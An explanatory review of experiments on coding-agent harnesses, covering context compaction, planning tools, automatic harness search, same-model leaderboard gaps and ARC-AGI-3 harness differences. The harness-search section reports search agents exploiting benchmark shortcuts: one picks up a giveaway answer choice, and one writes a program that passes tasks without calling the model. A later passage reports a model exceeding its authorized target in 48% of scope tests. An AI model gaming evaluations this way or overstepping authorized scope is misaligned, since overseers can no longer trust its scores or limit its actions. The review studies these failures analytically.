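Claude Code and OpenCode differ in their prompts, tools and compaction methods, so swapping them can't show which difference changed a score. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a coding harness whose parts they could change separately. They varied its context management, planning and tools and kept the rest of the loop the same. They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 (30, 120 and 550 billion parameters) and Mistral Medium 3.5. They ran each model once in each of 22 settings on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of version 2.0 that also has 89 tasks.

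### Making room in the context window

Without context management, a run in this harness ends with an error as soon as the history exceeds the context window. Fan and colleagues compared this baseline with four ways of freeing space: replacing old tool outputs with short stubs, using stubs but letting the model fetch the originals, having the model summarize older messages, and combining these methods but summarizing only when stubs don't free enough space. The table gives the average gain from the four methods, in percentage points.

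| Benchmark | 32,000-token window | 64,000 | 96,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.7 | 15.9 | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 2.8 |

The gain shrinks as the window grows because fewer unmanaged runs overflow it. On SWE-bench, 78.7% of unmanaged runs overflowed the smallest window and 8.7% overflowed the largest, while no managed run overflowed. The 2.7-point gain for the largest window is an average across four models: about 6 points for the 550B model, about 4 for the 120B model, and almost none for the other two.

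A small context window can make a larger model score below a smaller one. In a 32,000-token window with no context management, the 550B model solved 6.4% of SWE-bench tasks and the 30B model solved 9.4%. With management, the 550B model solved 51% to 58% and the 30B model solved 21% to 24%. The larger model tends to work for more turns, so it probably filled the window more often.

The four methods had similar success rates, so the choice of method mattered less than using one at all. The combined method was usually the cheapest because it needed fewer model-written summaries. Letting the model fetch the originals made no clear difference. It did better than plain stubs in 15 comparisons, worse in 14 and the same in 3. In more than half of the settings that offered the option, the model never used it.

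### Planning and special tools

With planning on, the model writes a task list, updates it with a special tool and receives the current list at every step. The full tool set has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while with the reduced set the model does all of this through the shell. Fan and colleagues tested both changes only with the 128,000-token window and the combined method of context management. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench tasks solved and the average cost per task.

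| Model | Plan and full tools | No plan | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2 ($0.09) | 13.6 ($0.02) | 10.2 ($0.03) |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0 ($0.34) | 46.6 ($0.25) | 42.4 ($0.35) |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8 ($2.33) | 67.8 ($3.31) | 69.4 ($1.11) |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 ($3.14) | 69.0 ($4.65) | 45.4 ($1.72) |

Planning raised the success rate only for the weakest model, which often stopped early when it had no plan. It never edited a file in 68.6% of its runs without planning, compared with 27.8% of its runs with planning. The two strongest models nearly always made an edit with or without a plan. Planning cut their cost by about 30%, mainly by reducing repeated checks after the edit. Their success rates fell slightly, but the drops were not statistically significant.

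Among the three Nemotron models, the special tools also helped the weakest most. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of the weakest model's shell-only runs ended after it tried to call tools that the harness no longer offered. Some of that loss may come from how the harness handles calls to unknown tools, much as OpenCode's parser caused most of SWE-Lego's failures. The 550B model did better with only the shell and cost less than half as much, because it could combine several operations in one command.

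Mistral's results depended on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, a third of its shell-only runs ended without an edit, and its success rate fell by 23 points. On Terminal-Bench, where it already used the shell for most actions, removing the other tools raised its score from 37.1% to 43.8%, but this gain was not significant. The full tool set also includes protections that the shell lacks, such as refusing to edit an unread file and checking code after each edit. The experiment therefore removes these protections along with the special tools, and some of the tools' advantage may come from the protections.

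### Shortening old results in a small window

Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested another package of changes in a harness called Yuj. The control version sends the model the full history and stops when it no longer fits in the context window. The treated version keeps the full history in memory but sends the model a shorter view of it. Once the prompt reaches half the context window, the harness keeps the four newest tool results whole and cuts older ones down to their beginning and end. The length limit for an older result halves each time the number of results newer than it doubles. In one run, this cut a result from 26,684 characters to 512.

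The treated version also detects stalled work, such as a command that keeps failing in the same way or a long stretch of reading without an edit, and adds a message telling the model to try something else. A few other rules prevent predictable command problems, including setup output that would fill the context window. None of this requires an extra model call.

Lewis ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a limit of 480 seconds per attempt.

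| Window (tokens) | Solved by control | Solved by treatment | Solved only by control | Solved only by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 | 5 | 34 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 | 9 | 20 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 | 10 | 9 |

Each version ran only once per task, but rerun noise is unlikely to explain the 34-to-5 split in the smallest window. The same settings also helped three other models in that window, raising Devstral from 22 solutions to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54 and Nemotron from 16 to 25, though Nemotron's gain was not quite statistically significant.

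The gain from shortening disappears in the widest window because the control almost never runs out of room there. Fewer than 1% of runs reached the limit. Many products start with much more fixed text than Yuj. Claude Code's fixed text would fill about four fifths of the 20,480-token window before any work began.

A larger window also helped more than the package. The control lost 59 solutions when the window shrank from 262,144 to 20,480 tokens, and the package recovered 29 of them. It used about twice as many turns and prompt tokens as the control, largely because its runs continued after the control's had stopped.

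Lewis never tested the parts of the package separately. Fan and colleagues got similarly large gains from stubs alone in a small context window, so shortening the history probably produced most of Lewis's gain, but the value of the stall detector is unknown. Both experiments used a baseline that stops when the window is full. Claude Code and OpenCode already compact their histories, so a developer using either is unlikely to see gains of this size.

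### When additions make old tasks fail

Developers keep adding to a harness after they release it. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how these additions affect tasks that an agent could already do. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks and released the required tools in stages, starting with those used by the most tasks. The agent attempted each task at the first stage that included all the tools it required, and again at every later stage. Those tools stayed available, so a fall in success must come from the additions or from chance. Ke and colleagues did the same with skill files and with specialist agents to which a lead agent delegates work.

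In the worst cases, performance on earlier tasks fell by a relative 5.3% as tools accumulated, 4.0% as skills did and 34.7% as specialist agents did. The 34.7% fall could reflect a single task, because it comes from GPT-5 in Codex on 63 tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*, of which the agent passed only about three (5%).

In the records of failed delegation on business tasks that the agent had stopped solving, it had more often stopped calling a specialist the task required than called new specialists unnecessarily, which was rare. A developer who adds an agent should therefore rerun the old tasks several times each and check which specialists the lead agent calls.

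Adding to the harness can also help. GPT-5 passed 26.0% of the business tasks with only the tools each task needed and 30.2% with the full catalogue, but it used almost three times as many tokens with the full catalogue. The extra tools presumably gave it other ways to finish a task. Extra skills made almost no difference on average, and GPT-5 hardly ever opened any.

### Automatic search over harness code

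A developer can also have one agent rewrite another agent's harness. The system in *Meta-Harness*, which produced the terminal harness with the faulty stopping rule, works in a loop:

1. A coding agent, called the proposer, reads a folder containing the code, scores and execution traces of every harness tried so far. The proposer was Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6.
2. It works out why earlier runs failed and writes a new harness.
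3. The system runs the new harness on a set of search tasks, without changing the model that the harness serves.
4. It saves the new code, scores and traces in the folder, and the loop repeats.

A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The full traces seem essential. In a text classification test, the median harness scored 34.6% when the proposer had only code and scores, 34.9% when it also had summaries, and 50.0% when it had the full traces.

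In the Terminal-Bench search, the starting harness scored 64.4%. The first two candidates fixed plausible bugs but also changed the prompt, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer attributed the drop to the shared prompt change, restored the old prompt and got 63.3%. After six candidates in a row had scored below the starting harness, the proposer left the loop unchanged and added the sandbox snapshot to the first prompt, which gave the best result so far.

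This looks like good experimental reasoning, but the scores may be too noisy to support it. They are consistent with 58, 53, 52 and 57 successes in 90 attempts. If outcomes varied as much as in Bjarnason and colleagues' typical setup, two runs of the same harness would differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

Noise in the scores may also have kept a real fault in the harness. In the second round, the proposer found that agents spent 15 to 40 extra steps confirming work they had already finished, so it removed the rule requiring double confirmation. The score fell, and later attempts to repair the rule also scored badly. The rule remained in the harness in which GPT-5.4 mini got stuck.

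### How much of the gain holds on new tasks

Choosing the best of many noisy scores makes a search look successful even when it has found no improvement. If ten candidates are exactly as good as the original and each score has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the highest score will be about five points too high on average. Rerunning the winner removes this error but can't show whether the harness overfits the search tasks. Checking for that requires new tasks, which *Meta-Harness* used in two of its three domains.

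| Domain | Final test on new tasks | Compared with | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Yes | Best earlier hand-designed harness | 7.7 |
| Text classification, nine new datasets | Yes | The same harness | 2.9 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Yes | No retrieval of solved examples | 4.7 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Yes | Ordinary keyword retrieval | 1.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Terminus-KIRA | 1.7 |

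The mathematics harness did better than no retrieval with all five models tested, including four that were not used in the search. Its lead over keyword retrieval is small enough to be due to chance. The gain on Terminal-Bench is one or two tasks out of 89, which is well within the variation between reruns. It was also measured on the same tasks that the search had used.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, repeated this kind of search with a similar method, AHE, and held out 34 Terminal-Bench tasks. Averaged over three models, the original harness and the one found by the search both solved 63.2% of the held-out tasks. With two runs per task, the experiment could easily have missed a real gain of a few points, but the results show no sign of a large one.

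Without tests to guide either method, making five attempts and letting the model pick one raised the average score from 68.2% to 72.3%, while harness search with the same budget scored 67.4%.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to identify where the gains come from. They gave the original harness as much computing as the searched one, and separately removed any shortcuts they found in the searched harness. If *S* is the score on the search tasks, the gain divides into three parts:

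extra computing = *S*(original with more computing) − *S*(original)

overfitting = *S*(searched) − *S*(searched without shortcuts)

remainder = *S*(searched without shortcuts) − *S*(original with more computing)

They applied this to Meta-Harness, AHE and SkillOpt, which edits only skill files. Across 21 settings with significant gains, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. The remaining third is an upper limit on real improvement, because some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed.

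Some shortcuts were blatant. In a mathematics test, 21 of the 35 search questions included an answer choice saying that another option was correct but a stronger result could be proven. This choice was right every time, and all three methods learned to pick it. For simulated household tasks, Meta-Harness wrote a 503-line program that succeeded on every search task without calling the model.

Testing on new questions from the same benchmark may not expose such a shortcut. Using the mathematics harness found by search, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 new questions that contained the giveaway choice but only 22 of the other 71.

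The remaining gains don't prove that the harness improved either. On SWE-bench, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts in most of the harnesses produced by the search, yet with two models the new harness scored below the original on held-out tasks. One of those gains was 8.3 points, which is consistent with solving four more tasks out of 48. Even if the new harness solved those four and lost none, two equally good harnesses would produce that result by chance one time in sixteen. Choosing the best candidate makes a chance gain more likely still.

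Newer studies have stricter designs. *HarnessCompass* (2026) runs its search on 50 SWE-bench tasks and tests the result on the other 450. *VERSE* (2026) tests on a later release of its benchmark. It also tells the proposer whether each apparent fix still worked on a rerun, which could prevent mistakes like those that noise may have caused in the Terminal-Bench log.

Harness search has produced convincing gains in some settings. Ke and colleagues tested Meta-Harness with GPT-5 several times on each held-out business task. It raised the success rate from 30.2% to 35.2% when tools accumulated, and from 8.8% to 18.5% when specialist agents accumulated. It produced no clear gain on tasks from *Agents' Last Exam*.

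The largest improvements came in games with unfamiliar rules, where an agent can keep testing its ideas. On the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Wang, Zhu and colleagues let the agent rewrite its memory, skills and tools while it played. Claude Opus 4.8's score, which compares its efficiency with a human player's, rose from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agent adapted each harness to a single game, so the scores don't measure whether that harness would work on another.

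## What leaderboards, release histories and deployments show

Public leaderboards often list the same model several times in different harnesses. The gaps between its scores can be far larger than those in controlled harness swaps. Liu and Han could place most differences on their larger set of tasks within 5 points of zero, while Zhang and colleagues cite a leaderboard gap of nearly 48 points. But leaderboard entries for the same model usually differ in more than the harness, so the gaps are harder to interpret.

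### Same-model gaps on leaderboards

The table shows four of the gaps Zhang and colleagues compiled. All four models date from 2025, so the scores themselves are out of date.

| Benchmark | Model | First harness (%) | Second harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HAL Generalist: 34 | SWE-agent: 68 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | GPT-5 | HAL Generalist: 12 | SWE-agent: 46 |
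| SWE-bench Verified | Grok 4 | SWE-agent: 58.6 | xAI's own: 72–75 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | SEAL: 45.9 | Claude Code: 55.4 |

The first two rows come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which ran the models in both a general-purpose harness and SWE-agent, a harness built for programming. These rows show that a general-purpose harness can be a poor choice for coding, but not what a developer would gain by switching from one coding product to another. The higher Grok 4 figure is for a harness from xAI, which sells the model.

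On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in SEAL, a standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code than in SEAL, so Zhang and colleagues put the range between harnesses at about twice the range between models. But the range between harnesses comes from a single model, and the six models' scores are close partly because all six are at the top of the leaderboard.

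Zhang and colleagues also cite WarpGrep, a search tool that added 2.1 to 2.2 points across models and reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. They take the reversal as a sign that model and harness interact. But gains this similar could reverse the ranking only if the two models were already within 0.1 points of each other or if only one of them had the tool, and neither case would show that the tool suits one model better than the other. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, which sells WarpGrep.

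Two newer tests give conflicting results for the same pairings of model and harness. Endor Labs, a security company, asks agents to write missing code that matters for security, and runs each pairing once per task. According to Tunguz (2026), a technology investor, GPT-5.5 wrote working code in 61.5% of these tasks in Codex and 87.2% in Cursor, a commercial code editor. danjcleary's *Harness as a Service* reports that GPT-5.5's scores in the same two harnesses differed by only 0.5 points on a benchmark that measures how much of a product specification reaches the agent's plan and final build.

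Tunguz concludes that the harness now affects coding scores more than the model does. In the Endor Labs results, though, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in Claude Code and Cursor differed by only 3.9 points, so the claim depends heavily on GPT-5.5's low score in Codex. That score could reflect a real weakness on this kind of task or a fault in how the test connects to Codex, like the faults that distorted Claw-SWE-bench.

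### One model at 70% and at 100%

The clearest current gap between harnesses is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with unfamiliar rules. A score of 100% means that the agent completed every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% (TecStudio, *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas*, 18 November 2026). The same model scored 70.3% in the benchmark's standard harness (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% under the same conditions as Astra's 100%, and 49.8% in the standard harness.

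ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ, using an earlier version of the model. The standard harness is a minimal interface that is the same for every provider, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's score and the cost of the whole test at each level of reasoning effort.

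| Reasoning effort | Score, standard (%) | Score, adapter (%) | Cost, standard (thousand dollars) | Cost, adapter (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

ARC Prize compares the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, which come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 80 points at low effort. With the adapter, effort level hardly affects the score, and the test costs less at every level.

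OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a plausible reason, based on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. Together, these changes raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut output tokens to about a sixth. OpenAI sells the interface that provides both settings and doesn't report a separate score for each.

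ARC Prize replied that leaving out provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. It now publishes labeled results from both harnesses. A buyer whose product preserves reasoning will learn more from the adapter score. The standard score compares models under the same condition, but that condition may be harder on models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%. Faisal gives no adapter score for it, so it's unclear from these results whether the order of the top models would change with the adapter.

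Scores on the same benchmark also differ greatly between models. Under ARC Prize's standard conditions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%. That 55-point gain is larger than the gain of about 30 points that GPT-6.2 Astra got from the adapter. One could therefore cite ARC-AGI-3 as easily to argue that the model matters most as to argue the opposite.

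More elaborate harnesses can raise scores even further, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. GPT-5.6 models scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and 13.33% with the official one. The team used more reasoning effort to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the higher score. This inflates the result but is unlikely to explain the whole 82-point gap.

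Competition entries have the further problem that their developers change many things at once. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard with an open Qwen model running in Codex. Frieder also compressed the model, trained it further on runs from that setup, and rewrote parts of its serving software. He credits no single component with the result. The entry does show that Codex can work well with another company's model, which Thangarajah and colleagues' relay did not achieve.

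### Thirty-five releases of one harness

Old versions of a harness allow a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can run them all with the same model. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code this way. Each release was run twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, always with the same Qwen model on the researchers' own server.

The average success rate was 30.5%, with no significant trend across releases (rank correlation 0.21, *p* = 0.23). Token use rose significantly. The first nine releases averaged about 391,000 tokens per task and the latest about 668,000, an increase of 71%, though the abstract describes it as "nearly double".

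The lack of a significant trend doesn't rule out a slow improvement. With 35 releases, a rough 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.51. The scores of individual releases, which ranged from 23% to 39%, are also less precise than the paper suggests. It dismisses random variation, partly because a statistical test found no difference between the first and second runs. But that test can only detect whether one round scored higher overall. The two runs disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for each release's average. Thirty-five equally good releases would then span about 10 points by chance. The actual span was 16, so some releases probably were better than others, but much of the fluctuation could be noise.

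The token increases are easier to trace. Version 0.1.5 came out one day after version 0.1.4 and solved the same share of tasks, 26%, but used 52% more tokens. Its developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output to the model. Both changes passed the project's automated tests, which check whether the code works but not how the agent behaves. Over the whole period, the opening prompt grew by about 8% and the number of model calls by 18%. Even if token use grows with the square of the number of calls, these two increases would raise it by only about 50%, so longer tool outputs may have contributed too.

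The study can't show that the development work was wasted. Some of it, such as support for other languages in the interface, had nothing to do with fixing bugs. Newer releases may also have been designed with newer models in mind, and the 600-second limit on each task could penalize a version that takes more steps. The study links feature-heavy releases with higher success, and changes to context management with lower quality. But each release combines many changes, so these links are best treated as hypotheses to test.

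### Complaints and developers' accounts

Outside a test like this, users often can't tell whether the model or the harness has changed. Codex averaged 12.4 releases a week during the study period and OpenCode averaged 18, compared with 0.8 for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Many coding agents install updates automatically. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* reports that users who notice a decline consistently blame the model, although one of the complaints it cites is about a change to the Codex harness.

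Issue reports are a poor measure of reliability. OpenCode received 8,621 in 278 days and Codex received 5,574 in 293 days, but those totals depend on how many people use each product and how readily they report problems. Failures per completed task would be a much more useful measure.

Companies' accounts of their own redesigns are more specific, but the companies usually have something to sell and choose which results to publish. Zhang and colleagues report that Vercel, which sells hosting and development tools, cut one agent from 15 tools to 2 and its success rate rose from 80% to 100%. My Weird Prompts' *Strip Your Agent to Bash*, a set of podcast notes, appears to describe the same case and reports that average run time fell from 274 to 77 seconds and token use fell 37%. The rise from 80% to 100% could mean one more success in five attempts. The model also stayed the same, so the case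 shows that the extra tools weren't helping that model. It doesn't show that a better model had made them unnecessary.

LangChain kept the same model in its coding agent but added new prompts, a self-checking loop and a checklist before completion to the harness. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of about 12 tasks out of 89. If LangChain developed these additions on the same tasks, some of the gain may not carry over to others. In the terminal harness that Pan and colleagues tested, a completion checklist helped keep GPT-5.4 mini stuck, so the same addition can help or hurt depending on the model and harness.

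Developers often change the model and the harness together. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model and an updated Codex harness together complete web tasks 1.9 times as fast as the previous setup. Readers can't tell from that figure how much of the gain would remain with the old harness. The announcement also quotes a customer who put GPT-6 Astra into the harness of Devin, a commercial coding agent, on launch day and saw improvements "right out of the box". OpenAI chose this testimonial, but it suggests that a mature harness can sometimes accept a new model without a redesign.

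### Whether stronger models need less harness

Anthropic's context resets are a better example of a model upgrade making part of a harness obsolete, because they became useless when Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4.5. A comparison by Ramp, a business finance software company, suggests that this may be a wider pattern. Ramp ran models in their native harnesses and in a generic harness that offered only a shell. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compares the results with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability.

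| Model | Intelligence Index | Native harness (%) | Shell only (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4 | 42.6 | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4 | 55.4 | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6 | 57.8 | −0.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4 | 60.6 | −9.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8 | 71.2 | +3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4 | 73.0 | −0.4 |

These six models are the extremes of a group of 13, so the table makes the pattern look stronger than it is. Across all 13, the index explains about 30% of the variation in the change (*p* = 0.051). Muse Wonder and GPT-6.1 Terra have almost the same index score, but one lost 0.8 points and the other 9.8. The developer may matter as much as the model's strength, since OpenAI's models had two of the three largest losses and the two strongest models in the table are from Anthropic. OpenAI's models may depend more on the tools they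 were trained with.

danjcleary's results point the same way as micjm's. On the specification benchmark, an earlier test had put Claude Opus 4.6 at 77% in Claude Code and 93% in Cursor. With Claude Opus 4.8, and again with Claude Fable 5, the two harnesses were 0.2 points apart. The harnesses may also have improved between the two tests, so the stronger models can't take all the credit.

Stronger models may stop needing tools and reminders that compensate for a weakness, while still depending on the harness for information. In a shell-only harness, a strong model still has its conversation history and can replace a missing search tool with a shell command. Similarly, Fan and colleagues found that a planning tool raised the success rate of only their weakest model. ARC Prize's standard harness, however, withholds the model's own earlier reasoning, which no model can recover unless it wrote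 good notes. This may be why GPT-6 Astra still gained 37 points from the adapter on ARC-AGI-3, even though it is far stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Zhang and colleagues cite "double-digit" gains from AHE, the automatic search method, as evidence that harness work still helps frontier models. But their own table lists a gain of 7.3 points for GPT-5.4. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested a similar search on held-out tasks and found no average gain.

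Durable state and permissions are useful however well a model scores on benchmarks. A server can crash after a payment whichever model requested it, and the next process will need a record of the call. Permissions limit the damage when a model does something it shouldn't, which better models may do less often. OpenAI tested whether models stay within their authorized scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But even zero violations in 300 cases would be consistent with a true rate of 1%, whereas a sandbox without access to a target blocks every attempt to reach it.

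A check on the quality of the work can become harmful when the model improves. A check that repairs 80% of wrong steps but spoils one good step in 200 helps a model that gets one step in 100 wrong. For a model that gets one step in 500 wrong, the same check lowers the chance of completing 100 steps from 82% to 58%. A developer who upgrades the model should therefore keep the permissions and the event log but test the quality checks again.
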